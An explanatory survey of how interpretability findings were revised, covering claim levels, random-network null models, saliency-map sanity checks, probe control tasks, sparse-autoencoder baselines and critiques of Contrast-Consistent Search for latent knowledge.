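# How interpretability findings were qualified or overturned: patterns across the episodes

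## What interpretability claims say and how they get revised

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Engineers choose how a network learns, but training sets the network's billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them why the network answers as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for the internal steps behind a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal.

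Researchers have published detailed accounts of what single neurons respond to, which components carry out a task and which concepts a model stores. Other researchers, and sometimes the same ones, have often tested these accounts later, on new inputs or with new methods. Some accounts held up. Many had to be narrowed, others failed, and a few regained support when the test that had counted against them turned out to be faulty.

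*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins the modern history of interpretability around 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus built tools for inspecting an image network and found that its early layers detect edges. Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers catalogued the grammatical information they could read out of a model's internals. Olah and colleagues started the "Circuits" programme in 2020, and Wang and colleagues published a circuit for a grammatical task in the early language model GPT-2 in 2023. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

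### Inside a transformer

Most current work concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this list in two ways. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions: a head gives each token up to the current one a weight and adds up what it reads there, in proportion to the weights. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. The MLP contains the neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. With h for the residual stream:

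h after the layer = h before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The stream at any depth therefore equals the token's starting representation plus everything the components have written so far, though a rescaling step between layers complicates this slightly in practice. The sum lets researchers ask what a single head or MLP contributed. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes at one point while processing an input.

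Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This complicates early work, which treated neurons as the natural unit of study. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

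### The basic methods

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run the model on labelled inputs, record the activations at one point in the model, and fit the classifier to predict the label. The usual linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it, and a sufficiently complicated probe may compute the property from other information in the activations.

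Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, and copies it into a run on a second input that differs in the respect under study. The effect is a subtraction:

effect = score of the normal run − score of the patched run

The score might be how much more likely the model is to produce the right next word than the wrong one. Steering also changes activations during a run, but it does so to change what the model writes. It replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. Adding this v makes refusals more likely.

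A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates each activation as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the dictionary's directions, and there are usually several times more of them than there are numbers in h. The z's are coefficients, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Standard training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|), which pushes the coefficients towards zero. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients. A researcher then reads the texts on which a coefficient is high and names its direction, for example "apology".

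A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained for low reconstruction error and few active coefficients. These are proxies for what the researcher wants, and neither measures meaning. The reconstructions also lose some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million directions. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

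A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They test whether the circuit is necessary by ablating it and checking whether the behaviour gets worse, and whether it is sufficient by overwriting everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness scores measure how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

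### Four levels of claim

These methods support claims of very different strength. For example, a small language model might continue "The boxes by the door" with "are" and "The box by the door" with "is". A researcher who suspects that one attention head, head 12, deals with whether the subject is plural could claim any of the following.

1. Reading: a property can be read from the component. A probe on head 12's output tells plural subjects from singular ones.
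2. Effect: changing the component changes the output. Patching in head 12's output from the singular sentence turns "are" into "is".
3. Mechanism: the component computes the property in the way described. Head 12 finds the subject of the sentence and carries its number to the place where the verb will go.
4. Coverage: the description accounts for the whole behaviour. Head 12, working in this way, is how the model makes verbs agree with subjects.

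The reading claim could be true while the effect claim is false. Most English plurals end in "s", so the probe may have picked up spelling, or the head may carry number information that no later layer uses. The effect claim doesn't establish the mechanism. Patching would give the same result if head 12 attended to the first noun in the sentence, whether or not it was the subject. To tell the two rules apart, the researcher needs a sentence like "In the kitchen the boxes", where the first noun is singular and the subject is plural. A correct account of the mechanism may still be incomplete, because another head may handle questions ("Are the boxes…?"), which the researcher never tested.

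Scope is a separate matter. An effect claim about all English sentences can be harder to defend than a coverage claim about twenty prompts.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ladder, taken from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Its rungs are association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The paper's running example is refusal. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If an intervention changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the prompts they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that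 the effect will hold up against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals).

### Evidence for one level, wording for another

Many of the later revisions were needed because researchers had evidence for one level of claim and reported it in the language of a higher one. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how common this mismatch is. They assigned two levels to each of 186 claims from 50 papers, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording asserted. Among the 185 claims they could score, the wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5%. Typically the gap was one level, as when a patching result was written up as "the circuit". The gap was two levels in another 12.4% of all claims, typically when a successful probe was written up as "the model encodes". Papers on circuits had the highest average rate of mismatch, 64%, and applied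 papers had the lowest, 35%.

The figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the labels under human oversight, and when seven language models repeated the exercise from fixed instructions, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. "The circuit" may just mean "the circuit we found", and counting such conventional phrases as harmless lowers the main figure to 47%. The treatment of verbs is also inconsistent. The codebook places "encodes" on the top rung, but the same paper's checklist for authors lists it under association. Strong wording also does not mean a weak result. One paper in the sample described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their count as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. The count is, however, good evidence that readers who take abstracts literally will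 often believe more than the experiments showed.

A circuit with a high faithfulness score reproduces the model's behaviour on the test inputs, but other circuits might score just as well, so the score does not establish identifiability. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call using such a score in place of an argument "validation metric substitution". They reviewed ten papers, several of them very well known, and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claim would follow. By their coding, five papers made the substitution outright, three made it partly, and the two that avoided it were critiques of methods.

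The logical point does not depend on how common this is, which Lin and Liu acknowledge they cannot establish from ten hand-picked papers and a single coder. Their follow-up on 30 papers had two coders, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it cannot show what the bodies of those papers contain.

### Four outcomes of a re-test

Suppose other researchers re-test head 12. If patching flips the verb in thousands of new sentences, the effect claim counts as upheld. If patching works only in short sentences, the claim counts as narrowed, meaning that it still holds but with a smaller scope. If a test on "In the kitchen the boxes" shows that the head picks up the number of "kitchen", the claim that the head finds the subject counts as overturned.

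The remaining outcome, reinstatement, takes longer. A second group might ablate head 12, see no change in the output, and declare the head irrelevant. A third group then discovers that another head takes over whenever head 12 is missing. Real networks compensate in this way, which researchers call the hydra effect. Because the ablation test was misleading and the original claim was sound, the claim counts as reinstated.

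A verdict of this sort applies to a claim, not to a whole paper. The kitchen sentence overturns the mechanism claim about head 12 but doesn't weaken the effect claim. In interpretability, repeating an experiment often gives the original numbers, but the original interpretation of them turns out to be wrong. "Failed to replicate" is therefore usually the wrong phrase, because it suggests that somebody repeated the experiment and got different numbers.

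One exception comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which describes an automated evaluator that re-ran the work of an AI research agent, including a study of how a model predicts acronyms. Many re-runs crashed. In the acronym study, the circuits overlapped, but a correlation that the agent had reported as 0.66 was 0.72 in all three evaluation runs. The second figure is better, but the discrepancy is still a problem if the procedure is supposed to give the same answer each time.

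Repeating a result is also different from extending it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) first set out to verify the findings of Ortu and colleagues on how models handle facts and counterfactuals. It then extended the work by testing whether those findings held in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with altered prompts.

A recent re-test on rhyme shows that a single verdict can be a poor description of a finding. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features and injected one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. They found the features with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative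 of the SAE that spans several layers.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, split this result into separate claims and tested them on four much smaller open models, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In all seven, steering worked at only one position, though the effect was large enough to change the text in only two. However, the position differed from the original one. In six of the seven it was the last token of the prompt, right next to the rhyme word, where steering may simply bias the choice of the next word. Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. When the models wrote the whole line themselves, steering there made the injected word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin also copied the entire residual stream at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme shifted in 11 of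 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying.

An earlier paper by Jacopin had presented similar position sweeps as a replication of Anthropic's figure, but they reproduced only its shape, not the evidence for planning. Jacopin calls the new result a boundary condition and avoids the word "refute". This caution is justified because the models were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method of finding features favoured those that directly promote a word over those that might represent a plan. The result doesn't challenge the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, but it does narrow the claim about language models in general. It perhaps narrows it only by size, since Hanna and Ameisen (2026) find rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges with scale.

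## Tests on networks that have learned nothing

Jacopin re-tested the rhyme finding on other trained models. Another check, which takes less work and is in some ways stricter, uses an untrained network as a null model. The researcher fills a network of the same design with random numbers, runs the whole analysis on it and sees whether an explanation still comes out. A random network has no concept of an apology, so if the analysis finds an "apology" feature in it, finding one in the trained network is weak evidence that training put it there. Researchers have also left the network unchanged and randomised the labels or parts of the interpretability method.

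### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) whose signal predicted the emotional situations in the photographs. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues retell this story and produce a similar result in a language model.

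The scanner worked properly. The trouble was the number of tests. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose an analyst tests 200 voxels, none of which has anything to do with the photographs. The expected number of false hits is

200 × 0.05 = 10

If the tests are independent, the chance of no hits is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each voxel then has to pass a threshold of 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, and the expected number of false hits falls from 10 to 0.05.

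In their own version of the dead salmon experiment, Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an early language model from Google, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens and split the averages at each layer into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Some components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also had some success predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not seen. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect the individual correlations to survive a correction.

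They call this the easy case. In the harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would give. A statistical correction can't remove such an effect, because it isn't due to chance. Even a BERT with random weights gives each word its own vector, so a review containing "awful" has a different average vector from one containing "wonderful". With enough examples, a probe can learn the difference, using information that was already in the text. The result would replicate on new reviews, and more data would make it more significant.

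The comparison has to change instead:

learned part = score on the trained network − score on the randomised network

If a probe scores 85% on the trained network and 70% on the random one, training accounts for only 15 points, even though the probe beats guessing by 35. When Méloux and colleagues applied a test of this kind to probes, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially. They consider passing such a test a low bar, since false positives of this sort are only part of a four-way classification of what goes wrong. They also point out that null models are unusually easy to create for neural networks. A researcher can randomise the whole network, a single block, or only the orientation of the activations, and each choice tests a different explanation.

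### Saliency maps

The best-known null test in interpretability is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for "bird" would change if pixel x changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation alters this calculation by setting negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and it tends to produce a crisp outline of the object.

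Adebayo and colleagues randomised the networks' learned weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. Separately, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

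When the network was randomized, the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, changed as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, however much of the network was random. They also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network. For these two methods, the test overturned the claim that the maps show what the network has learned.

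Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. Both multiply a gradient by the image, so the image shows through, and a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks had been randomised. But the underlying values had changed. Their correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included, but stayed high when signs were ignored. This narrowed the claim for these methods. The values do depend on the network, but someone looking at the picture may not be able to tell.

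A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), reported the same main pattern, that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld objected to the test itself, arguing in 2021 that some of its results might come from the tasks and not from the saliency methods. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the digit's pixels matter for almost any task, so good maps of two very different networks may look alike. Using simple tasks of their own design, they concluded that some of the original findings may be artefacts of the tasks.

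Binder and colleagues (2023) raised two further problems with the test. Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure, and channels with large activations there tend to keep contributing strongly to the output, so even a faithful map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps easily score well, because one noisy map does not resemble another. They concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking saliency methods.

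Researchers had begun to treat passing the check as a selling point. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient-times-input so that a handwritten 3 no longer showed through when the network had trained on random labels. That is an improvement, but a map of pure noise would hide the 3 as well. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) correctly describes the check as a necessary condition. The maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) changed a good deal under randomisation, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees, but the change shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

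### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a null test to catch probes that work out a property by themselves. The network keeps its training and the labels become random. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. "Cat" might always be a preposition. No language model has learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them word by word. The useful quantity is the difference:

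selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on real tags and 93% on random ones, and a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The first probe has a selectivity of 4 points and the simpler one 26, so the simpler probe is much better evidence about the network despite its slightly lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes were not selective on ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era. Selectivity could also change which layer looked better. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged slightly more accurately than those on the second, but were considerably less selective.

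High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe has memorised its task. A comparison with a random network is still needed, because part of what the probe detects may come directly from the input words rather than from anything the network has learned.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In early 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on several random versions. One was the model before its first training step. Others had new random weights, scaled to match those of the trained model, and some of these kept the trained model's word vectors.

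They also needed an example of real failure. They fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's vector, so that even "the" produced a different input each time it appeared.

The SAEs were scored by automated interpretation. A language model reads texts on which a latent (one entry in the SAE's dictionary) is active and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other examples. If the predictions are accurate, the latent counts as interpretable. On 100 latents from each SAE, the scores for random transformers were far closer to those for trained transformers than to the noise control's. Reconstruction measures followed a broadly similar pattern.

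Heap and colleagues offered two possible reasons. One is that text is already sparse, because any sentence contains only a few of the many words and topics there are. Suppose a word's vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero coefficients and D holds the directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The coefficients z are the same as before, and only the directions have changed. An SAE could recover z from such a layer even though it had learned nothing. The other possible reason is that random networks create sparse-looking structure themselves. In toy experiments, the outputs of small random networks were fairly easy to compress sparsely even when the inputs were ordinary Gaussian noise. The authors found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more.

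The first version also contained evidence that the trained and random models differed. It used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, with zero meaning that all the activation fell on one token. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, so the random models' latents mostly responded to one token or a few.

A commenter in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE…*, emphasized this. "Active on the word *file*" is about the easiest kind of description to write and check, so a dictionary full of such latents gets a good average score. The commenter noted that the random-model latents sampled in the paper's appendix were all of this type, and that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic's researchers found single-token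 features there too, but could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training had added structure beyond the distribution of tokens. The comment is informal but fits the entropy measurements.

In 2025 Heap and colleagues suggested that SAEs give limited insight into the computational structure a model has learned. They revised the paper in January 2026, and it became a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In the revised abstract, they write that trained and random transformers get similar scores "in many settings" and that high average scores are not enough by themselves. They now criticise the scores and no longer suggest that SAEs fail. The experiments supported this narrower claim from the start, since one of the measures in the first version did distinguish trained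 models from random ones.

### Frozen sparse autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has two halves. The encoder determines which latents are active on an input and how strongly, and the decoder holds the dictionary's directions. Training normally sets both. Korznikov and colleagues trained three handicapped versions:

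- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start has to stay at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, which largely fixes in advance what triggers each latent. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

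The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. On automated interpretability, the best handicapped version scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and trains a probe on that latent alone. On this test it scored 0.69 against 0.72. Causal editing swaps latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo", so that the model should place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French. The score averages success at the intended change and success at leaving everything else alone, and here the handicapped version scored 0.73 against 0.72.

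These headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The table shows results for BatchTopK, a common type of SAE. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
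|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest competitor, but its directions can still change substantially during training. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent may be useful at 0.6. Their tests with tighter limits partly address this objection. With the limit at 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a learned direction, probing fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, both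 slightly worse than the trained SAE.

The interpretability result has a similar weakness. The score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder controls, and in both decoder baselines the encoder learns freely. The frozen encoder is therefore the proper null for this measure, and it scored much lower, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5).

An edit that changes nothing still scores about 0.5 on causal editing, because it leaves all the other facts intact. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a tie between trained and frozen SAEs there means little. One SAE with a frozen decoder on Llama reconstructed nothing and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing.

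The paper's word "match" therefore overstates the result somewhat. In 30 comparisons across models and layers, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction every time, at probing 21 times and at editing 20 times. But the margins on probing were often only a few points, which weakens earlier arguments that used these scores to show that an SAE had found the model's own features.

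Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, and the researchers counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, a BatchTopK SAE recovered 297 directions (9%) and a JumpReLU SAE, another common type, recovered 225 (7%). Both explained 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones. When every direction was equally common, each SAE recovered only 3 but still explained 67% of the variance.

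The test is hard because about 20 features share 100 dimensions, nearly three times as crowded as 160 active latents in Gemma's 2,304. Of the four types of SAE, all but TopK did badly. TopK picks the largest coefficients for each input separately, whereas BatchTopK picks them across a whole batch. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

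It is still unknown whether TopK's advantage on synthetic data carries over to real models. On real activations, frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive with the trained one, as with the other types of SAE. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the advantage is an artefact of the simple synthetic setting, but that doesn't follow. Their main finding is that the scores available for real activations can't be used to confirm that an SAE has found real features, so they can't be used to show that TopK has failed to find them either.

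Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the frozen baselines. The closest thing to an independent check is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits SAEBench, the standard suite that supplied the probing and editing tests. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. On single-latent probing, two SAEs have to differ by about 0.035 before one run of each can reliably separate them. The headline gap between frozen and trained SAEs was 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three training runs, but the test's imprecision probably still explains some of the tie.

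Two other measures in the suite were worse than insensitive, because at some settings they fell as an SAE trained, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin's most reliable measure was a newer probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect differences of about 0.004. Running the frozen baselines on it would be more informative than any comparison so far.

### What a tie can show

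When a trained system and a null model score the same, training may have added nothing of the kind researchers were looking for, or it may have added something the score doesn't measure. The test alone can't show which is true. Either way, the score is no longer evidence for the claim, and a researcher who relied on it needs other evidence.

For SAEs, at least some evidence supports the second explanation. Entropy distinguished trained transformers from random ones, and reconstruction distinguished trained SAEs from frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs by eye on CLIP, a model that links images and text. In two of the four layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many trained features in the other two layers were ambiguous. None of this establishes that a typical SAE feature is one the model uses.

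A result that clearly beats a null model rules out only the explanations that the null includes, such as the sparsity of text or the size of the dictionary. It doesn't show that "apology" is the right name for a latent. Different claims also need different nulls. A random transformer is a poor comparison for the claim that patching one particular latent has a special effect. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, a 2026 paper on a network that forecasts market volatility, instead uses other latents chosen at random.

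The frozen-SAE paper changed its emphasis in the same way as Heap's. The February 2026 version concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 concludes instead that current metrics can't certify that features are meaningful, and the revised text states explicitly that it gives no verdict against SAEs. Such a verdict would need different evidence, such as SAEs performing worse than simpler methods at steering or probing, the tasks people wanted them for.

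## Comparisons with simpler methods

A method can do far better on a trained network than on a random one and still find nothing that a simpler method would miss. To check for this, researchers test a simpler method on the same task. Such comparisons weakened several well-known claims, although some of the comparisons were unfair.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, using a probe trained without truth labels. Human labels contain mistakes, and no labels exist for questions that no person can answer. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), instead relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

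CCS turns each question into two texts. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. The researcher records the model's activations at the end of each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. Without this step, the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word. A linear probe p then gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimises the average of

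[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

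Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, and balancing their answers between the two options, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. In a further test on the model UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of the model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. (Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, and not the false answers in it.)

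Burns and colleagues explained these results by arguing that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. Most later criticism concerned this explanation, not the accuracy figures.

The first evidence against the importance of the logical loss in Contrast Consistent Search was in Burns and colleagues' own paper. They took the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair, found the first principal component of the differences, and classified each question by which side of zero it fell on. This method doesn't use the logical loss, and it scored 70.1%. Burns and colleagues took the result as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and therefore easy to find. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, took it as a sign that the pairs account for nearly all of the performance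 and that the loss adds very little.

Emmons also gives a short calculation, credited to Nora Belrose, that helps explain the near-tie. Let a and b be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. Both have an average of zero after the subtraction, so

variance of (a − b) = average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab

Principal component analysis (PCA) on contrast pairs finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. If a and b are the centered activations of a pair projected onto that direction, the variance is the average of (a − b)², or a² + b² − 2ab. The squared terms are large when both activations lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The term −2ab adds to the variance when a and b have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA is simpler than CCS, but it isn't independent of it, because it already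 rewards much of what the CCS loss was designed to reward.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested an even simpler method, probes with random weights and no training. On some easy datasets they averaged 75% accuracy. A small part of this comes from the scoring. The CCS loss is the same for a probe that gets every answer right and one that gets every answer wrong, so Burns and colleagues reversed all of a probe's answers whenever its accuracy was below 50%. If probes guessed at random on 400 test questions, this would raise their average only to about 52%. The rest must come from the activations. Presumably, once the averages are subtracted, much of the remaining difference within a pair is related to the answer, and even a random direction picks up some of it.

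Burns agreed in the comments that future work should use random probes as a baseline. He still considered the advantage of CCS large, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth, and he doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. In a second experiment, Roger trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, forcing each to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly over the 20. Roger concluded that models have many truth-like features, but Burns suspected that the probes were all picking up the same one. An example from the discussion shows how this could happen. If every true statement lies at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), each axis separates them perfectly, so probes along different axes would be perpendicular and still find the same distinction.

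### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the explanation fails even in principle. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0

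A probe that detects the letter k can achieve the lowest possible loss, so a low loss can't show that a probe has found truth. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that anyone can alter an existing probe to give any set of answers without changing its loss, if the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. These theorems only establish that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to detect the letter k, and even if one could, training might never find it. They acknowledge this, and most of their paper consists of experiments on what the methods find in practice.

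The simplest experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Each altered prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On the original prompts, CCS, PCA and the standard clustering method k-means all classified the reviews well. On the altered prompts, all three fell to 50% accuracy. PCA and k-means had learned to distinguish the two added words instead. Many of the CCS probes had too, some with 100% accuracy, but others had not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

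Real reviews don't end in "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The probe could be detecting a character's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may only detect whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the text.

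In a subtler version of the experiment, the prompt included examples in which Alice answers correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right ones, so the simpler methods were more reliable in this case. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would.

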